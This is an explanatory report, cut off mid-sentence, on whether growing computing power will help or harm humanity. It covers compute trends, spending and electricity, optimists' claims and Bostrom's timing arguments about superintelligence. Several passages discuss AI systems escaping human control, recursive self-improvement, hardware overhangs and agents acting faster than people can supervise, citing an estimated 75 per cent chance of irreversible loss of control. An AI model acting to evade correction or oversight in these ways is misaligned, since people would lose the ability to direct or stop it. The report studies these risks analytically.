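# Could ever-growing computing power harm humanity? The arguments and the evidence

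## What is computing power, and how fast is it growing?

Computing power is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. It has grown exponentially for decades, and in the past few years companies have bought enormous amounts of it to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Many people expect further growth to bring medical cures, wealth and scientific knowledge. Others argue that past some point it makes a catastrophe more likely, because machines become more capable faster than anyone learns to understand or control them. Both sides use the same few terms and growth rates, but they often mean different things by them.

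### Terms and orders of magnitude

*Compute* means computing power used for a task. It can refer to an amount of calculation or to the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. Because chips vary widely, analysts count hardware in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, works out such figures from company filings, disclosures of power capacity and analysts' reports, because the companies publish little.

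Amounts of calculation are measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. An H100 can perform at most about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) of these a second at the precision common in AI training.

*Training compute* is the calculation used to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to fit data or earn rewards. The largest known training run, by Epoch AI's estimate, produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need almost 16,000 years for that, so developers run huge numbers of chips side by side. *Inference compute* is the calculation used to run the finished model. One answer takes little compute, but OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts inference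 at roughly half of the company's compute in 2025.

*Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over twenty years, that makes ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that people have stated the law in many incompatible ways, and he prefers to track operations per second per dollar.

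*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a method needs for a given result. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a way of splitting a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of N points, the number of steps is proportional to N² with the older method and to N log N with the fast one. On the same machine, a million points would take a trillion steps with the older method and about twenty million with the fast one.

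A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the two-point gap is less than two months of progress.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. Nobody has good measurements of either, and the magnitudes are disputed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to pace AI, assumes that a company racing at full speed gives half its compute to making models more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, which includes alignment. Its estimate of the danger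 is a contested judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example puts the chance of irreversible loss of control at 75 per cent over an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything.

### Three kinds of growth

"More computing power" can mean cheaper chips, bigger training runs or a bigger total stock of chips. These trends are moving at different speeds, and people worry about them for different reasons.

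Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, edition of 5 November) reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In May Epoch AI was still using a historical rate of about 30 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on the period measured. Cheaper chips matter most to fears of misuse, because a capability that only a rich company can afford today comes within reach of small groups, especially if a developer has released an *open-weight model*, whose internal numbers anyone can download and run. Cheaper chips also weaken any law that sets its threshold in FLOP, because more people can afford to cross it each year.

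The compute used in single training runs has grown much faster. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the central estimate, it doubles every 5.2 months. The trend is least certain at its recent end, because Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Some people fear that larger runs will produce abilities nobody planned. Developers can use *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas, to predict a model's average error from its size, data and compute, but not to predict which skills will appear. Large runs are also the obvious target for a *compute cap*, a rule that limits how much compute can be used in a training run, held by an actor or devoted to a purpose.

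The total stock of chips sets how many copies of a finished model can run at once and how many experiments researchers can try. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock, which includes chips sold earlier, roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the accounts. Google's chips are evidence against a slowdown, since its supplier Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

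Several of the most serious worries concern this stock. One is a *hardware overhang*, much more hardware than current AI uses, which a new method could exploit at once. Another is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. This requires chips to run both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research. A third is loss of control, to the extent that it results from more AI systems working than people can supervise.

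### Sites, spending and electricity

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. Announced plans suggest slower growth. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about eleven months. Growth would be faster if a company built a bigger site that it has not yet announced.

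Electricity use has risen along with performance. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have published its annual capacity in gigawatts, had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt supplies roughly a million American homes, and the largest single sites now draw nearly that much.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Some of this goes to things other than AI hardware, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI drives the increase. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' spending in the third quarter alone at over $210 billion, up 84 per cent from a year earlier.

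Data centres' electricity use is growing far more slowly than any of this, partly because data centres do much besides AI and partly because newer chips do more work per watt. According to the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and their use should double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The world consumed 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Data centres therefore use a little under 2 per cent of the world's electricity now and would use about 3 per cent in 2030. Some estimates are far higher than the IEA's. The computer scientist Andrew Chien told Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman’s AI empire will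 devour as much power as New York*, that computing could reach 10 or 12 per cent of the world's power by 2030.

### How long can buyers keep it up?

The computing power used in training runs has been growing fivefold every year, an increase that Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would take more than four and a half years to deliver. The rest of the growth comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 49 per cent annual gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, very close to the measured growth in training compute. Because growth factors multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, which attribute about three-quarters of the growth to extra spending and one-quarter to better chips. This split is rough, since the two rates cover different years. For the chips sold worldwide,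 spending accounts for a bit over half of the growth.

Part of the extra spending on training has paid for longer runs. Training runs have become about 40% longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs beyond nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If current trends continue, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027.

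Growth driven by purchases can last only while buyers can pay and suppliers can deliver. Money is already tight. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion of cash from their operations, according to Reuters figures in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Investment exceeded operating cash for the first time in data going back to 2011. The firms have turned to borrowing, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months, and Bank of America thinks investment by the big cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, as *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports.

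Suppliers are also struggling. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the IEA expects shortages of memory, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to last for years. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can carry, and the agency says some will never be built. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of outside capacity for lower spending than analysts had predicted, but said demand still exceeds supply.

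Epoch AI's November dashboard says that the trends appear set to continue through 2030, but its May essay calls the scaling of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". By the essay's calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, a 20 per cent share passes 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does, and sustaining a fourfold rise would mean more than doubling annual investment from a base of around $1 trillion, which only an economy that AI had already sped up dramatically could afford.

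The essay's argument is the stronger one. Four more years at the present pace would make a training run about 150 times as expensive as it is now, and it is hard to see who would pay for that without an unprecedented economic boom. Computing power would still grow a great deal after a slowdown, because companies that held their spending flat would keep adding increasingly better chips to the stock for years. Physical limits would not prevent growth on this timescale either. Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter allows switching about 100,000 times faster than in current computers.

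### Better methods multiply the hardware

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the compute, a developer with unchanged hardware can do what used to take three times as much. Researchers use the term *effective compute* for physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold in one year and 225-fold in two.

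The factor of 3 is much less certain than the factor of 5. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching a 2012 image-recognition result took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published language models and found a halving every 8 months, or growth of about 2.8-fold a year, which is the source of the round figure of 3. Combined with the factor of 5, their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months implies that effective compute grows between 9-fold and 26-fold a year. Older work on other kinds of software suggests slower progress. Sandberg cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which found that gains from better algorithms were often 50 to 100 per cent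 as large as those from hardware. With chips now improving by 49 per cent a year, that ratio would make effective compute grow only six- or sevenfold a year.

These studies measure different things, so an average of their results would not mean much. The multiplication also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but a method that helps a huge model may do nothing for a small one.

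Epoch AI reported on 18 November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Counting chips alone would have missed more than half of the increase in agent capacity, or a little under two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. A rule based only on hardware would also miss this kind of growth.

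### The question

Neither faster nor slower AI development is automatically safer, because speed affects two kinds of risk differently. *State risk* accumulates while the world stays in a given condition, such as using powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. A risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. *Step risk* comes once with each transition, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, slower development adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless somebody uses the extra time to make the systems safer.

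The question is whether further growth in computing power, at about its present speed and under today's laws, company policies and international agreements, should be expected to help humanity or to harm it. Whether computers have been good for people so far does little to settle this, because someone can be glad of every chip made up to now and still fear the next hundredfold increase.

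## Why do people expect more computing power to do good?

People who bought more computing power in the past usually got something useful from it. Weather forecasts became more accurate, oil companies drilled fewer dry wells, and productivity rose. Optimists about AI expect similar benefits on a much larger scale, and several of them run or finance the companies that are buying AI chips.

### What earlier increases bought

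Economists usually measure computing by the money firms spend on it, which hides how much more computing a dollar buys each year. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured computing power directly. They collected records, some going back to the 1950s, of how well systems performed and how much computing power they used in five fields: chess and Go, which are familiar tests of machines against human skill, and weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding (predicting the shape a protein folds into), which matter to the economy. For each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, so the slope gives the gain in performance that came with each tenfold increase in computing power.

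| Field and measure | Gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go, Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, error of three-day temperature forecasts | one-third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding, match with the real shape (0 to 100) | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
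| Oil, success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the time trend | 33 |

An Elo rating summarises a player's results. A lead of 242 points means the stronger program should score about 80 per cent against the weaker one.

The figures for weather forecasting are the most consistent with one another. Three-day forecasts by NOAA, the American weather agency, missed the actual temperature by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew by about half each year, or roughly eight tenfold increases over those 45 years. If each tenfold increase cut the error by a third of a degree, the total would be 2.7 degrees, close to the actual improvement of 2.8. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, though that is the value of all forecasting,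 not just the improvement.

The oil and protein figures are much less reliable. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five models with usable data on computing, too few to separate the effect of extra computing from that of better design. For oil, Thompson and colleagues set out to study four companies and ended up with only BP. They estimate that the growing difficulty of finding oil lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year, while the 70 per cent annual growth in its computing would have raised it by only about 10. Together, these estimates imply that the success rate fell by 4 points a year for two decades, so the 43 in the table is hard to take at face value.

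It is also hard to tell how much credit computing deserves, because two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers have tested the link directly. For example, NOAA can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two, to see whether a machine twice as fast would give a better forecast. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, which they are unlikely to have done if computing made no difference.

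This is good evidence that computing helped, but it doesn't show that computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in computer chess. Algorithms improved over the same years, and a regression on computing power alone includes the effects of anything else that was rising. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, running on a single desktop computer from 1994, would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997. That difference is hard to reconcile with a share of only 12 per cent for everything besides computing power.

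The paper also cites older estimates for whole economies. In 2013, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel attributed more than a third of productivity growth since 1974 to information technology. Earlier work by Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh and by Oliner and Sichel credited it with nearly all of the late 1990s improvement in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. These estimates cover information technology as a whole, so cheaper computing accounts for only part of the gains.

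### Why each gain costs more than the last

In all five fields, steady improvement took exponentially growing amounts of computing. In chess, for example, if each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million, a hundred times as many. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height makes eight times as many boxes. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide with more detail inside each, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

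Economists express this with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. Thompson and colleagues use

Y = A · L^α · K^β · IT^γ

where Y is output, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, IT is computing power, and A is everything else. The exponents say how strongly output responds to each input. Their estimates of γ range from 0.02 to 0.11, against 0.25 to 0.4 for ordinary capital in studies of national economies. With an exponent of 0.05, as in chess, doubling the computing power raises output by about 3.5 per cent. Doubling an input with an exponent of 0.3 raises it by 23 per cent. Computing has mattered so much because its quantity grew by factors of thousands or millions, which no other input did.

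Falling chip prices made that growth in computing power affordable. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, the same budget buys ten times as much computing power after just under six years. If chips stopped getting cheaper, each further third of a degree of accuracy in the forecast would cost ten times as much as the one before. Thompson and colleagues worry about this as Moore's law weakens.

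Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore requires multiplying those resources. He also says that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. He thinks the investment is still worthwhile because the value of each successive step grows faster than exponentially.

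Suppose each tenfold increase in spending raises a model's intelligence by one fixed step. If each step makes the model ten times as valuable, spending earns the same return at any scale. If each step only doubles its value, costs soon exceed earnings. Altman claims that the multiplier keeps growing, but he offers no data. The claim is plausible for tasks with a threshold, since a system that can almost design a working drug is worth very little, while one that succeeds is worth a great deal. It is implausible for weather forecasting, because nobody would pay ten times as much to reduce the error by another third of a degree.

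### What the optimists expect

Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) predicted that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots now do both. He expected such programs to work on assembly lines in the following decade, and later to do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. In a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he explained the title to mean that the cost of intelligence would halve every two years or so, and that people could have twice as much of what they value in the same time.

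In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of 23 September, Altman (2025) wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth (passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman*, 2025). He argued that people short of compute would have to choose between the two, so he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. The Independent noted that reaching this rate would probably take years.

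Fortune (2025) reported that 10 gigawatts is what New York City draws in summer and more than the peak demand of Switzerland or Portugal. It is also about five times OpenAI's own capacity at the end of 2025. Adding a gigawatt a week would bring 52 in a year, and running that equipment around the clock would take about 455 terawatt-hours annually, nearly as much as all the world's data centres use now. Altman does say "maybe", but in the passage he gives no reason why 10 gigawatts should be enough for a cure, or why 2 would not be. A candidate cure would also have to go through trials in patients, which take years however fast the computers are.

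Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes an economy that runs on compute, in which how much a computer can do for someone would depend on how much compute is available. In April 2026 he predicted that small teams would do what used to take much larger ones and that more people would be able to turn an intention into software, science or a company, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*. That month he told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that there would never be enough compute to meet demand and that society would have to decide which problems deserve the largest data centres. OpenAI has acted on this belief, and Brockman has an obvious interest in others sharing it. Quartz (2026) reported his court testimony that the company spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and would spend $50 billion in 2026.

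The investor Marc Andreessen made the broadest case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published by his venture capital firm, a16z. He argues that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from health to creative work, and that human intelligence produced science, medicine and modern living standards. AI adds to the intelligence that everyone can use, so it should improve almost everything. But he moves too quickly from individuals to societies. Some of the benefits of intelligence, such as a high-status job, go to one person instead of another, and making everyone smarter doesn't create more high-status jobs. The optimistic case is strongest for medical knowledge, because one person's cure takes nothing from anyone else. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put biology and health first among the benefits he hopes for in *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he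 says in the same essay that many implications of powerful AI are dangerous.

### The argument in four steps

The writers differ in emphasis, but their case comes down to the same chain:

1. More compute gives more capability.
2. People use most of the added capability for things they value.
3. The gains spread widely.
4. Harms appear gradually enough for people to correct them.

Most critics of rapid growth accept the first step, and many accept the second. Most of the dispute is about the last two, because someone can believe that AI will cure diseases and still expect a few owners to take most of the profit, or a disaster to happen before anyone can react. Some optimists add that faster progress is itself safer, which would make the fourth step easier to defend.

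The record supports the first step well, although each equal gain requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. For AI, new scientific results also provide some evidence, but the most striking ones are often hard to check. Anyone can check one result from May 2025. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

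Critics soon pointed out that a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. That method works only when a × b equals b × a, which fails when the entries are blocks of a larger grid. It therefore can't repeatedly break a big problem into smaller ones, as AlphaEvolve's and Strassen's methods can. AlphaEvolve's result stands, but it saves only about 2 per cent of the multiplications each time the problem is split. Compute did contribute, since the developers found that the system did worse with only a small language model. AlphaEvolve was still a tool in the old sense, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

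### Does the extra capability go to good use?

Charles Rosenbauer, who founded a computing company, disputes the second step in *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* (2026), an essay for Palladium Magazine. He notes that a laptop costing less than $1,000 may do trillions of calculations a second, many of them just to display formatted text. Thirty years ago, a computer with a millionth of the power could have done most of what his text editor does. He cites Wirth's law, which says that software becomes less efficient faster than hardware becomes more efficient. In his view, the world is short of ideas for using compute, not compute itself. If so, the money for better chips will run out before chips reach their physical limits, because the cost of making them is also rising exponentially. The masks that print a chip's pattern cost $1 million for an older generation and $40 million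 for a recent one.

Optimists can reply that people rarely foresee what computing will be good for, and the best example comes from Rosenbauer's own history. Nvidia launched its GeForce 256 in 1999 to draw video games. Within a few years, scientists were using such chips to simulate protein folding at least twenty times faster. The same technology later made machine learning practical. Researchers had tried it in the 1980s but lacked the computing power.

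The reply shows that people can find uses for idle capacity, but not that they usually do. Successes are easier to remember, and virtual reality, which was also supposed to absorb spare computing power, has not come into mass use. Rosenbauer concedes that AI is an exception for now, because he sees no limit yet to how much hardware it can use. Brockman went further at a conference reported in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He said compute was already short with perhaps 10 or 20 million people using AI agents, a small fraction of the number who use ChatGPT.

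That answers the charge that chips will sit unused, but it doesn't show that they will be put to good use. Buyers pay for what benefits them. Two firms may each spend a fortune on AI advertising and cancel each other out, and a fraudster's demand for compute counts as much as a hospital's. In the historical record, the success rate of oil wells measures BP's gain, not whether the world needed the extra oil. Better weather forecasts are easier to call a public benefit, because a farmer, a power company and a family in the path of a hurricane can all use the same forecast.

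Rosenbauer's objection also gives people who fear AI little reassurance. If computing power is abundant and ideas are scarce, the machines needed to use a single new idea, good or bad, already exist.

### Do the gains spread?

Andreessen bases the third step on greed. Whoever owns a useful technology makes the most money by selling it to all 8 billion people, so sellers keep cutting the price until nearly everyone can afford it. The prices of cars, electricity and mobile phones fell this way, and in 2023 people could already use advanced AI for free. Altman similarly compares AI to the transistor, which benefited almost everybody, so few people think about its makers.

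This argument is persuasive about access. A free chatbot gives useful advice to people who could never afford a lawyer or a tutor. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* adds that people can test a business idea before hiring staff, and that flexible access may help those with disabilities or caring duties and those who live far from big cities. But Brockman's economy runs on compute, and The Decoder notes that people will have to be able to pay for it.

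The effect on incomes is less clear. Andreessen says that machines raise pay because they let workers add more to production, and employers pay workers according to what they add. This holds when a machine helps a worker, but if the machine can do the whole job for less, the worker is worth no more to the employer than the machine costs to run. Andreessen calls the fear of lasting job losses a fallacy, since the amount of work is not fixed and cheaper goods leave people with money for new things that others must produce. If AI did replace all human labour, he expects prices to fall to almost nothing. But people would still need some income to buy even cheap goods, and Altman expects the price of land and other limited resources to rise, perhaps dramatically.

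Altman put the worry most bluntly in 2021, when he wrote that power would shift further from labour to capital and that most people would end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt. He wanted to tax companies and land and make everybody an owner. He estimated that about half of Americans owned no shares or land at the time. In March 2026 he said that a worker who can't outdo a chip upsets the balance between labour and capital, and that he doubted anyone knew what to do about it, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a paper by OpenAI proposed moving taxes from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, and raised the idea of taxing automated labour. William Gale, the tax economist who debated Altman at the 2022 seminar, liked the idea of shared ownership but thought a robot tax was a very bad idea. He argued that nobody can say what counts as a robot,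 because even a washing machine saves labour.

Gale also doubted that productivity would double everywhere. Cutting hair takes as long as it did centuries ago, and health care and education depend heavily on human contact. If these services stay expensive while wages in other work fall, many people could struggle to pay for a nurse even if they own remarkable software.

The third step is therefore much weaker under today's laws than speeches about abundance suggest. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman writes that with abundant intelligence and energy, people could in theory have anything else, but he makes good governance an explicit condition. More computing power supplies the intelligence, but nobody has shown that it leads to good governance.

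### Will harms come slowly enough?

At the 2022 seminar, Altman said he didn't expect human-level AI to arrive in a single day or week. OpenAI wanted progress to be continuous, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt and developers could find problems early. He later gave this as one reason the company releases products early and often. This policy makes sense for harms that show up in ordinary use and can be undone, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice.

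In the same answer, however, he called a roughly constant rate of change better for the world and said he expected the process to accelerate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch of its GPT-5.5 model in 2026 that he expected progress to speed up, and called the last few years "surprisingly slow". Both may be right about the technology, but courts, schools and parliaments won't speed up just because the models do. Gale thought technological change could go too fast, even though economists generally want more of it. If driverless cars replaced every taxi driver overnight, he said, the disruption would be severe, while over many years the drivers could move into other work. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz more harshly accuses Altman of persuading readers that all will be fine when by default it clearly will not.

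Andreessen relies less on gradual change. He accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI, and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He calls the fear that AI itself will do harm a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster has. But a program without wishes can still do damage if it competently carries out a badly chosen instruction while nobody is watching. He also mostly assumes that people will remain in control, which is what his critics dispute.

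The historical record from the five fields covers only cases in which people directed the tool and could check the result before it had major consequences. A person decides what to do with a weather model's forecast, and within days everybody knows how wrong it was, while a chess program that blunders only loses a game.

Brockman describes AI agents that sort bug reports, answer colleagues' messages and deal with one another, while people provide oversight and guidance. He says people must stay accountable and inspect the end result, as they would with a contractor who builds their house. But an agent can send a message or change a file before anyone checks its work, and extra compute lets far more agents run than one person can follow. Decades of progress in forecasting and chess programs don't show how often this kind of supervision fails.

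## Could faster hardware be bad even if most of its uses are good?

People could put almost every new chip to good use and still end up worse off if the chips also brought forward one very dangerous event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) about the arrival of superintelligence, a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He acknowledged hardware's real benefits, including the internet, but still concluded that more of it was probably bad.

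### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes his argument that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it.

Faster hardware also lets people build AI systems with less understanding, because hardware can partly stand in for good software. A Go program can reach a given strength by running a clever method on a modest computer or a crude method on a huge one. A developer with enough computing power can try many designs and keep one that works without knowing why, which makes it hard to predict when the system will fail.

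More hardware would also make the transition more abrupt, because a new system could draw on a larger hardware overhang and improve very quickly. People would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting the system's access to hardware. Cheap computing also helps small projects compete with large ones, and Bostrom thinks small projects are less likely to care about safety. The argument about small projects seems the weakest today, because a frontier training run costs far more than a small group can pay.

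Bostrom also sees some benefits. An abrupt transition makes it more likely that one project will get so far ahead that it has no serious rivals. He calls such a power a singleton and thinks it may be safer than several competing powers. Hardware also helps people think together. Personal computers led to the internet, where people worried about AI found one another and worked out many of the ideas in his book. But he suspected that computers were already good enough for most of this and that further improvements would add little.

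He concluded that more hardware seems bad from an *impersonal* point of view, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. From a *person-affecting* point of view, which counts only people who already exist, he thought speed was probably good, because advanced technology might save them from dying.

Three of his four points are about how faster hardware could make the transition itself more dangerous, whenever it happens. The other is about timing, and an earlier transition is worse only if the extra years of waiting would have done more good than harm.

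### What a year of waiting costs

Delaying superintelligence also carries risks. An asteroid could hit or a nuclear war could start in any year, and the total danger from these "state risks" grows the longer people are exposed to them. Creating superintelligence is mainly a "step risk", a large danger concentrated around one event. If it goes well, the system might protect people from asteroids and wars, so delay could leave them exposed for longer.

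Suppose the step risk is 10 per cent, the top of the range of medians that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers. Suppose also that the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and that a successful transition would end it. If the transition happens now, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If it happens in a year, humanity has to get through the year first and then through the transition. Call the step risk after that year q. The delay helps only if

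0.999 × (1 − q) > 0.9

This holds when q is below about 9.91 per cent. The year therefore has to cut the step risk by slightly more than 0.09 percentage points, less than a hundredth of its original size. In general, with a step risk p and an annual state risk s, the cut must exceed

s × (1 − p) / (1 − s)

A high step risk makes waiting cheaper, because humanity has less chance of enjoying the benefits that the delay postpones.

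A state risk of 0.1 per cent a year is high by some estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war, about the same from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. Together, these come to about 0.002 per cent a year. If these estimates are right, almost any useful safety research would justify the wait.

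The paper gives a better reason to hurry, which is that other technologies might arrive first, such as synthetic biology that lets anyone make a deadly disease. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity survive them. But these technologies also pose step risks, and faster computing may bring them sooner too, so it matters which technology it speeds up more.

### Counting only people now alive

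The sum changes for someone who counts only people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If a successful superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, a person alive today has to survive ordinary mortality as well as state risk during the delay. The condition becomes

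0.992 × 0.999 × (1 − q) > 0.9

and the year must now cut the step risk by about 0.82 percentage points, roughly nine times as much as before.

Bostrom's own models make waiting look even worse. In them, the average person can expect to live 40 more years and has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. For a delay of a year or two, that rate is about three times too high, because much of the world's population is young. It is more reasonable for long delays, during which today's young people grow old.

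| Yearly cost of waiting | Cut needed if the step risk is 10% | Cut needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| The same, plus ordinary deaths at today's 0.8% | 0.82 points | 0.45 points |
| The same, plus ordinary deaths at Bostrom's 2.5% | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. Both might think that a year of work would cut a 10 per cent step risk by half a percentage point. The one who takes the impersonal view should want to wait, because a year's delay takes away very little of a future that might last millions of years, and others will be born to enjoy it even though 62 million people will miss it. The one who takes the person-affecting view, which counts only living people, should not want to wait, because on that view those 62 million people lose everything and nobody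 is wronged by never being born.

The two views differ more as the delay gets longer. A ten-year delay passes the impersonal test if it cuts the step risk by at least 0.9 points, but at today's death rate it would have to cut the risk by about 8.5 points to pass the other test.

The person-affecting case for speed also depends on superintelligence being people's main hope of a longer life. *Superintelligence 27* points out that people who hold this view should become cautious again if other technologies give them even a modest chance of living much longer. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate by 90 per cent, for example, the one-year threshold would fall from 0.82 points to about 0.16.

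### How much risk would a living person accept?

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes it would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an average of about 1,400 more years. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as

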